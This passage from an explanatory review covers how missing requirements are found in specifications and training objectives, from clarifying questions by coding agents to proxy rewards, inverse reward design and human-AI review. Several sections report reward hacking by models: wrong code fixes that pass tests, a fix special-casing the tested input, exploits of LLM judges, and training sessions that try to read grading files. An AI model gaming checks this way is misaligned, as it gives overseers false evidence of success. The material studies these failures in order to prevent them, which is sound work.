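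Another approach, used by Edwards and Schuster (2026) in *Ask or Assume?*, is to have one agent write the code and another look for what the instructions leave out. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4 per cent of a set of programming tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones. Fang and colleagues also found this method the best of those they compared with their own.

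### Training models to ask

Training can improve a model's questions too. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received up to one point at the end of each task, depending on the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than which facts database queries tend to lack.

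Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an even smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to write questions about software faults for another model to use. They rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, not redundant, likely to be answered, and about the kinds of information that had mattered most in earlier tests. An error message, for instance, tended to help more than a description of what the program should have done.

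| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model made up three-quarters of the loss caused by the missing information, and did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for questions the user could answer, the share of faults fixed fell to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than not asking. In the formula for the value of a question, *q* therefore mattered a great deal, but it remained low. Even after training, only 37 per cent of the questions had an answer in the full report.

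### What a simulated client can't show

In all of these benchmarks, the assistant questions a simulated client that has a list of requirements or a complete description of the task. The score depends on how much of that information the assistant extracts. This is a reasonable test for requirements that a person knows but has not stated. HiL-Bench even requires every gap to have a single correct answer, which the researchers store in advance. But a real manager might not have an answer yet, and might reply, "I hadn't thought about weekends. What do other clinics do?"

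The conversations behind SWE-Clar suggest that a simulated client can know more at the start than a real one. On average, 69 per cent of the requirements that came up after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients probably had the later ones in mind all along, but others may have thought of them only when they saw a draft. Li and colleagues put all the requirements on the simulated client's list in their final form, so it can explain at the start something that the real client may have taken weeks to work out.

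To draw out a requirement that someone would recognise but can't yet state, an assistant has to show them something. These benchmarks don't reward that. CONTRA comes close to showing the user something, because before it asks a question it has already found an input on which the two answers lead to different results. It could show the user both results and let them choose. A clinic manager who had no opinion about a "48-hour rule" might quickly form one after seeing that Monday's patients would get their texts on Saturday.

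Simulated clients are probably also easier to deal with than people, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge of the one in Ambig-SWE. They don't get tired of questions or forget what they said an hour ago. But they do make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it, and at least 300 of the 4,418 first drafts were wrong, even though the client had the complete requirements. Simulated clients can also be less helpful than people. The one in the website interviews volunteered nothing, while a real client who is asked about search might well go on to complain about the old site's menus. Neither simulated nor real clients will mention tacit knowledge, such as the receptionist's habit of phoning one confused patient, unless a question happens to prompt it.

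The tests are least informative about requirements that nobody knows yet, and training on them might even make assistants worse at finding those. Suppose an assistant asks the clinic's manager how patients with dementia remember their appointments now, and the manager doesn't know that some rely on a relative seeing the letter. HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to any question with no stored answer and lowers the agent's precision. During training, the model would lose 0.1 points for asking it, and the 8-billion-parameter model would be penalized in a similar way for a question the user couldn't answer. Both would learn to avoid such questions. But at the clinic, the manager's "I don't know" would be a good reason to ring a few families before the letters stop.

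## What can be found missing from an objective before an AI is trained on it?

An assistant can ask a clinic manager what a plan leaves out, and staff following the plan will often fill gaps with common sense. An AI in training does neither unless its developers arrange it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward in future. The reward function, the rule that computes this reward, is nearly always a proxy objective, meaning a measurable goal that stands in for everything the designers care about. Omissions in it are especially dangerous because training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that uses up something the designers value but forgot to count.

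### When more optimisation makes things worse

Suppose a website owner has 10 units of screen space to divide between advertising, *a*, and articles, *b*. The owner values both, and the true value of a split is ln *a* + ln *b*, where the natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The owner gives a program the proxy objective ln *a*, which counts only the advertising.

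| Advertising, a | Articles, b | Proxy, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

If the website starts with 2 units of advertising, the program helps at first. Adding a little more advertising increases the true value at a rate of 1/a and reduces it at a rate of 1/b, so the true value rises as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. Moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) then raises the proxy from 1.61 to 2.20 but lowers the true value from 3.22 to 2.20. The proxy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, so going from 9 units to 9.99 adds only 0.10 to it but takes 4.50 off the true value.

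A weak program that stopped at (5, 5) would have left the owner better off, and nobody would have noticed the omission from the objective. Good results from a weak optimiser are therefore poor evidence that an objective is safe to give to a strong one.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person always wants more of each. Once the limited resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't go. A machine receives a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can get.

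The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute at its floor may or may not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every level of true value *u*, the set of possible states of the world worth at least *u* is compact (roughly, it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction). In plain terms, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any *u*, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy pushes the true value down to *u* or below. If it fails, there is at least one incomplete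 proxy for which this isn't guaranteed.

The website meets the condition, provided we measure each attribute by its logarithm. Changing the example shows which assumptions carry the result:

- **The attributes compete.** If extra advertising took no space from the articles, the program would have no reason to remove any.
- **One attribute can't fully replace another.** Suppose the owner cares only about the total in two bank accounts. A program that moves all the money into the first account, and even overdraws the second to do so, does no harm.
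- **The floor is low enough.** If a rule reserves 1 unit for articles, the program stops at (9, 1). If the rule reserves 5 units, it stops at (5, 5), the best possible outcome, although the proxy still leaves out articles.
- **The objective stays fixed and the program optimises it fully.** The theorem gives no date by which the harm begins, and a real training run may end before then.

The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall, so an omission doesn't always lead to the "arbitrarily low overall utility" mentioned in the paper's abstract. The paper gives the example of a content-recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, worth 20. If the proxy adds up only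 revenue and engagement, its maximum is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, worth 14.1. This loss of about 30 per cent is serious but limited, because pushing either omitted attribute below zero would use up resources in this formula instead of freeing them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies can work. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to keep revising the proxy. The website's owner could count advertising until the two uses of space are balanced, then stop the program or count articles instead. This works if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to respond. But the owner has to notice that the articles are disappearing and know how much they matter, so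 this remedy helps little with an effect that nobody monitors.

The theorem suggests how a reviewer can rank an objective's omissions. The worst omissions are attributes that compete with something the objective rewards and could fall a long way. The theorem also suggests a simple repair, which is to set a minimum for an omitted attribute. A minimum is often easier to write down than an exact formula for how much the attribute is worth.

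### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that training reinforces because it scores well on the proxy objective, although it fails the intended one. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled in one place to collect points instead of finishing the race. A mistake that the tests fail to catch is not reward hacking. If a programming agent accidentally leaves in a timing fault, Krentsel and colleagues would call that an ordinary false acceptance. They would call it reward hacking if the agent removed a safety lock because the program then runs faster.

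*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the program that rewarded it checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct final pair, so copying the hint earned the reward. During training, reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. When the researchers audited every answer the checker had accepted and corrected the training accordingly, the model got 97.2 per cent right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers did nearly as well, at 95.2 per cent. However, the auditors knew the full rule, whereas the designer of an incomplete objective either does not know it or has forgotten to write it down.

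### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot that meets a situation its designer never considered can reason about what the designer probably wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass. When the robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't mention, it drives straight through if it takes the reward literally.

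Their method treats the written reward as evidence about Alice's true reward, gathered on the maps she had in mind. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on those maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the training maps)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when Alice is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward Alice wrote. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that doesn't, so the robot can't tell which is the true reward and should treat the value of lava as unknown.

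The robot then picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a detour is worth −2. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that chose by the average would cross. The cautious robot takes the detour because crossing could be worth −10.

In simulations on maps with 5 per cent lava, robots that used the method avoided lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers describing each patch of ground. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into one of the known terrain types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which led to errors by the literal robots. Robots using the method faced a harder inference, because they had to reconstruct from the raw numbers a reward that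 Alice had based on the classifier's labels.

The method shows where the written reward gives no guidance, but it doesn't identify the missing requirement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. The tests used small grids and a simulated designer whose mistakes followed a simple formula. Real designers may have more systematic blind spots.

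### Reading preferences from what people have arranged

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. If a room that someone has lived in for years contains an unbroken vase, the person has probably been walking round it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers preferences from such evidence. For each of many possible sets of preferences, the algorithm calculates what a person with those preferences would have done before the robot arrived. It gives more weight to the sets that make the room's present state likely, then adds the inferred preferences to the written reward.

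They compared it with a robot that took its reward literally and with two general precautions, one penalising any change to the room and the other penalising actions that cut off future possibilities.

| Test | Literal reward | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost possibilities | Preferences inferred from the room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
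| Avoid a toy train that moves by itself | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Keep harvesting apples, with no stated goal | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, with no instruction to do so | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase that was never on the person's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The penalties can stop a robot from doing damage, but it can't learn from them that someone wants the apples picked. The method fails in the last row because the person never had a reason to go near the vase. The intact vase is therefore no evidence of whether they care about it, and the robot breaks it.

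The invented clinic's old letters are similar evidence, since somebody must have added the instruction to fast on purpose. But no one arranged for relatives of patients with dementia to see the letters, so the clinic's records would contain no sign that doing so mattered.

Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and they chose by hand which features it could notice. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced some of this with learned models and moved from grids to simulated robots. In some cases, the algorithm learned to balance a running robot on its front leg from a single snapshot that included the robot's speed. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a messy room may mean only that its owner has been too busy to tidy it, and no better algorithm could remove this limit. *Reward-rational (implicit)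 choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as one source of evidence among several, including more direct ones such as rewarding or punishing a robot. This seems the most sensible way to use the state of the world.

### Checking reward functions for self-driving cars

Simple arithmetic can expose serious faults in an objective before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues drew up eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail.

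One check compares the scores a reward function gives to two trips that anybody can rank. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

The next check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked score the same:

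G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. Driving then breaks even with staying parked when one-third of trips succeed, so it scores better even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would score driving above staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate that the researchers roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

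Most of these faults are in the weighting, because the functions did include collisions. The check for missing attributes is less exact. A reviewer lists what matters in a drive and compares the list with the reward function. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. If a function rewards progress and leaves out the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Official measures such as miles per collision, which covers only distance and one kind of bad event, are no more complete.

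Knox and colleagues also found that the objectives in 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits instead of results. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designers add such terms to speed up learning, which can be hard because a severe crash penalty can teach an unskilled program never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can write down the true objective separately and phase out the added terms as the program improves.

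Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions. It argues that people can't realistically check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes starting with programs that generate critical traffic situations. That is a fair objection to looking for every loophole by hand, but a person can compare crashing with staying parked in a few minutes.

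### Stress-testing the principles given to language models

Companies that train chatbots also write objectives in prose, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. These documents set out how a model should behave, and other models use them to judge its answers during training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI to generate situations that such documents don't settle.

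The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept about 300,000 varied ones. Twelve models answered them, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

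A clear specification should lead models to similar answers, so disagreement between them should point to unclear passages. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. All five broke it in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps to find problems, though in most of the disputed scenarios at least one model complied.

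The 70,000 figure is not a count of gaps, since the twelve models came from four companies with different principles, and differences in training can also make models disagree. The verdicts on compliance are uncertain too, because any two of the three language models used as judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. If one judge's verdict of non-compliance is enough to count an answer as a failure, the 9.7 per cent figure rises to 49.4 per cent.

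The method finds some omissions, but it is better suited to finding conflicts because every scenario sets two values against each other. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others just refused, but the judges passed them all because the specification didn't say how helpful a refusal should be. The method will tend to miss problems on which all the models agree. It could also miss a consideration that no Claude model had expressed, because the values came from Claude's conversations.

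### Screening training tasks for loopholes

When developers train a model to program, the reward usually depends on whether its code passes a set of tests. Anything the tests don't check is missing from the objective. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, by writing repairs that pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each successful attack alongside the repair by the software's own developers to see whether the two behaved differently.

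| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a repair with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference involved a case described in the fault report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The right-hand column is the safer estimate of faulty tests, because it covers cases where the tests missed something the report required. The other differences might be harmless, or they might involve requirements missing from both the report and the tests. The 49 tasks came from only two software projects. Still, the stronger attacker found more than twice as many loopholes in the same tests, so one model's failure to find any is weak evidence that a better model won't.

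The comparison with the developers' repair was essential, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of that repair, 31 per cent of its apparent exploits were the correct fix. Language models were also unreliable at closing the loopholes. Of the new tests they wrote, 61.9 per cent rejected the developers' own repair, much as models in earlier experiments invented requirements when they wrote tests from a description. In a later, larger effort, Rajan kept only tests that accepted the correct repair and rejected the wrong one when run, and obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. This method requires a correct solution to compare with, which the designer of a new objective often lacks.

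Some wrong fixes had already been used as good examples in training. Rajan checked 873 successful attempts from a public training set and found that 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the correct repair on a case in the fault report. A reviewing model classified about a third of these (6.9 per cent of the total) as wrong and most of the others as harmless. One wrong fix made an exception for the exact input that the test used.

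AI developers now do similar screening themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes letting an agent try to hack the training tasks and discarding every task it hacked. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, first requires each checker to reject the starting state and accept a finished one. A checker could do both and still omit half of the instruction, so a second stage tests whether it captures what the instruction asked for. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes comparing task descriptions with tests and having a model audit trial runs, because inspection alone may miss mismatches. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, or feeding a checker many odd inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts.

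### Finding an omission by review or by exploitation

Review can show that a loophole exists without showing whether a model will learn to exploit it in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied language models used as judges to reward answers to maths problems. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 such patterns, then used the judge to train a small model. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the pattern the judge had accepted most often in only six.

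A better prediction also takes into account how often the model produces each pattern before training:

exposure = answers per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted

Suppose each step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time earns about 1.2. The first will probably take hold sooner, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs.

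On its own, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them more often. All 14 patterns were also known in advance, so the formula ranks loopholes that someone has already listed. In some runs, a second pattern later overtook the first, so closing only the most likely loophole may not be enough.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when hacking will become common rather than which loophole will come first. They learn from a few smaller training runs, then simulate others. By reordering the same training tasks, they found schedules that ran 96.6 per cent longer before hacking set in. Reordering delays hacking but does not fix the objective, and the method covers only hacking that developers can already detect.

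Optimisation can reveal an omission that no reviewer would have listed. One example is the key-value store that didn't store anything, although it came from an agent repeatedly revising a program, not from training a model. But a training run reveals only what a particular model happened to try, and by then the model has learned the behaviour. Rajan cites research in which models that had learned reward hacking in programming tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Repairing an objective each time something goes wrong can also fit it too closely to the trials. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions until the car drove acceptably, and the resulting functions may suit only the program and the roads used in those trials.

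Someone also has to notice the exploitation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions every one to three days, across 147 kinds of task. The developers looked for attempts to read the grading files and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning points. They also rebuilt the best-scoring results to check what those results did. An omission such as passenger comfort might leave no such traces, because a car that brakes too hard can earn an ordinary score without doing anything unusual. A reviewer with a list of what passengers want could find that gap before the first training run.

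## Do people write more complete specifications with an AI's help?

A model's list of omissions improves a specification only if the people responsible for it recognise the real omissions and reject the rest. They could do worse with the list than they would alone. A few recent experiments suggest that AI help makes specifications somewhat more complete, but hardly any of them counted omissions.

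### People alone, AI alone and both together

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People found about 50 per cent more flaws when they saw the critiques, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

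*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. But a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided, and someone writing a specification mostly wants to know whether the AI's help improves their own work.

Requirements researchers have seldom compared the specifications people write with and without an AI's help. As *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) points out, studies aimed at practitioners tend to treat models and people as competing writers of requirements. In Hymel and Johnson's *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), for example, GPT-4 and a human expert each turned fifty ideas for software projects into requirements, and the people who had submitted the ideas rated both versions.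 They thought the model's requirements matched their wishes better and rated them about 10 per cent more complete, though the paper calls the difference in completeness only a trend. *ReqBrain* (2025) reports that evaluators thought a specially trained model's suggestions were missing from a specification and made it more complete. Neither result shows what an expert would have written with the model's help.

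*Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared people, AI and combinations of the two. Two groups of three software professionals wrote requirements for a system to book meeting rooms and laboratories. One group worked without AI, and the other used an online discussion platform with a built-in AI writer. The researchers also had a language model write two more sets of requirements, one from the description of the problem alone and one from a transcript of the first group's discussion. Two specialists rated the four documents.

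| How the document was produced | Completeness | Clarity | Overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people without AI | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AI alone | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Three people with the AI writer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI, from the first group's discussion | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first and last rows are the most interesting to compare because both documents came from the same conversation. The group may have mentioned requirements that it didn't write down, which the model then included from the transcript. If so, recording the meeting would be an easy way to prevent some omissions. But the model may also have added requirements that nobody mentioned, and the researchers did not separate the two. The AI documents were also clearer, which can make a document look more complete than it is. Each method produced only one document, so a different group of three could easily have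 changed the order.

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment. GPT-4o then rewrote the requirements, using facts about each person's education and experience. For 43 per cent of the 130 revisions, participants said the model had added something they hadn't stated but considered important. They said 35 per cent of the revisions helped them understand their own needs and 5 per cent introduced errors.

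This is fairly direct evidence that a model can bring out requirements people would recognise if shown. However, the model elaborated on requirements that people had already written, so the study doesn't show whether it would have noticed a missing topic. The study also had no group that tried again without AI. A simple warning led most of the business students to add objectives, so participants might have thought of some of the additions they credited to GPT-4o if they had tried again on their own.

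*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Thirty-four students inspected the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. They looked for nine kinds of fault, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. Their scores, which combined precision and recall, were about 8 per cent higher without ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They took about as long either way. Students who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7 per cent between sessions, compared with about 12 per cent for those who began without it. With two groups and two sessions, it is hard to separate slower learning from ChatGPT's direct effect on scores. The students used models from spring 2025, and none of the nine kinds of fault was an omission, so the study is weak evidence on whether AI helps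 people find what is missing.

Assistance worked better for people checking legal documents. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and a court grants one only if the filing meets a set of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked filings with an assistant were more accurate and took 24 to 34 per cent less time, depending on the requirement. Their precision generally rose, with no sign that recall fell.

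One likely reason for the difference is that the legal reviewers already had a list of requirements, and the assistant could point to the relevant passage for each. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers also did better once they had particular items to check. People who write specifications seldom have such a list. *ImReq* (2026) describes ten practitioners, mainly from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand. Nine had problems with incomplete requirements, and none of the ten used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review requirements. An assistant might help such people just by giving them a list to work through, even without special insight into their project.

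Researchers could test this with an experiment that none of the studies above ran. They would take a finished project whose late additions were recorded and give its original description to several teams. Each team would first write its own requirements. Some teams would then get an AI's suggestions, while others would spend the same time on a second attempt with guide words and a warning that their list was probably incomplete. The researchers would count how many of the recorded additions each team found.

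### The cost of false alarms

Someone has to judge every suggestion an AI reviewer makes, including the bad ones. If each takes the same time to judge, the cost of finding one omission is

minutes per omission found = minutes per suggestion / precision

At two minutes per suggestion, the cost changes with precision as follows.

| Precision | Suggestions judged per real omission | Minutes per real omission |
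| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 |

If checking each suggestion takes two minutes, raising precision from 50 to 75 per cent saves little more than a minute per omission found, while letting it fall from 10 to 2 per cent adds 80 minutes. Two minutes is realistic, since the experts who rated the LENS system's suggestions spent about two and a half minutes on each.

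Spending ten minutes to find an omission is worthwhile if the omission would otherwise take up two hours of staff time at the invented clinic. In that case, at two minutes per suggestion, reading the suggestions saves time as long as more than 2/120 of them, or 1.7 per cent, are real omissions. If the average omission would take only five minutes to fix later, more than 40 per cent of the suggestions have to be real.

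An AI reviewer's later suggestions can be much less useful than its overall precision implies. Suppose it makes 40 suggestions, with the most promising first, and each takes two minutes to check. Five of the first 10 are real omissions, but only three of the other 30 are. Overall precision is 20 per cent, so finding an omission takes ten minutes on average. But checking the last 30 suggestions takes an hour, or 20 minutes for each omission found. After the first 10, the clinic's manager should ask whether another omission is worth 20 minutes.

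The calculation also assumes that people judge every suggestion correctly. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings with an AI's help. Some accepted the AI's false positives, and experts working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Microsoft researchers tested a new interface meant to make the errors of computer-using agents easier to spot. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

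Less experienced people may also fail to notice bad suggestions. In the study by Mircea and colleagues, experienced participants reported errors in six of their 50 revisions, while the others reported errors in one of their 80. The others could have missed some errors, or GPT-4o could have made more mistakes with the experienced group's requirements.

The best way to deal with false alarms is to make them quicker to reject. At a precision of 20 per cent, cutting the time spent checking each suggestion from two minutes to 30 seconds reduces the time per omission found from ten minutes to 2.5. If each check still took two minutes, precision would have to rise to 80 per cent to save as much time. An assistant could quote the sentence where the problem arises, or describe a case in which the plan fails. "A patient books on Friday for Monday and gets no reminder" is easier to judge than "consider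 edge cases in scheduling". The legal assistant's citations probably helped in the same way.

### Shared blind spots

Asking a second model might reveal omissions that the first one missed. Engineers applied a similar idea to software in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each answer. This works best when the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't make the others more likely to fail on it.

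Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, but the reported statistics imply only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

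Some of the shared faults were omissions by the student programmers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later examined the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). They found that some students had made equivalent mistakes, and that others had made apparently different mistakes that still caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

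*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and found the same pattern. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this mistake appeared across companies and languages.

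Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. In a group of three, the other two programs outvote a program like that, but voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three share. At the 95th percentile voting barely helped, with a single program failing on 429 inputs and a group of three on 419.

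Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if wrong answers were picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

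Errors that coincide make a panel of models less informative than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so people share errors too, but less.

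Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. They calculated how often both would accept the same false claim. If we count missed omissions instead of false claims accepted, their formula becomes

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

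where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each reviewer misses an omission, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses half. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 25 per cent. The average correlation in the study was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, under one method of reading the models' internal judgements. Those correlations would give 34 and 31.5 per cent. If each reviewer missed 40 per cent instead, two from the same family would both miss about 25 per cent. In this example, better reviewers help more than more varied ones. The correlations come from true-or-false questions, so these percentages are only an illustration, but the study's own results were similar. Mixing families changed the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that method, and from 8.4 to 8.9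 per cent with another.

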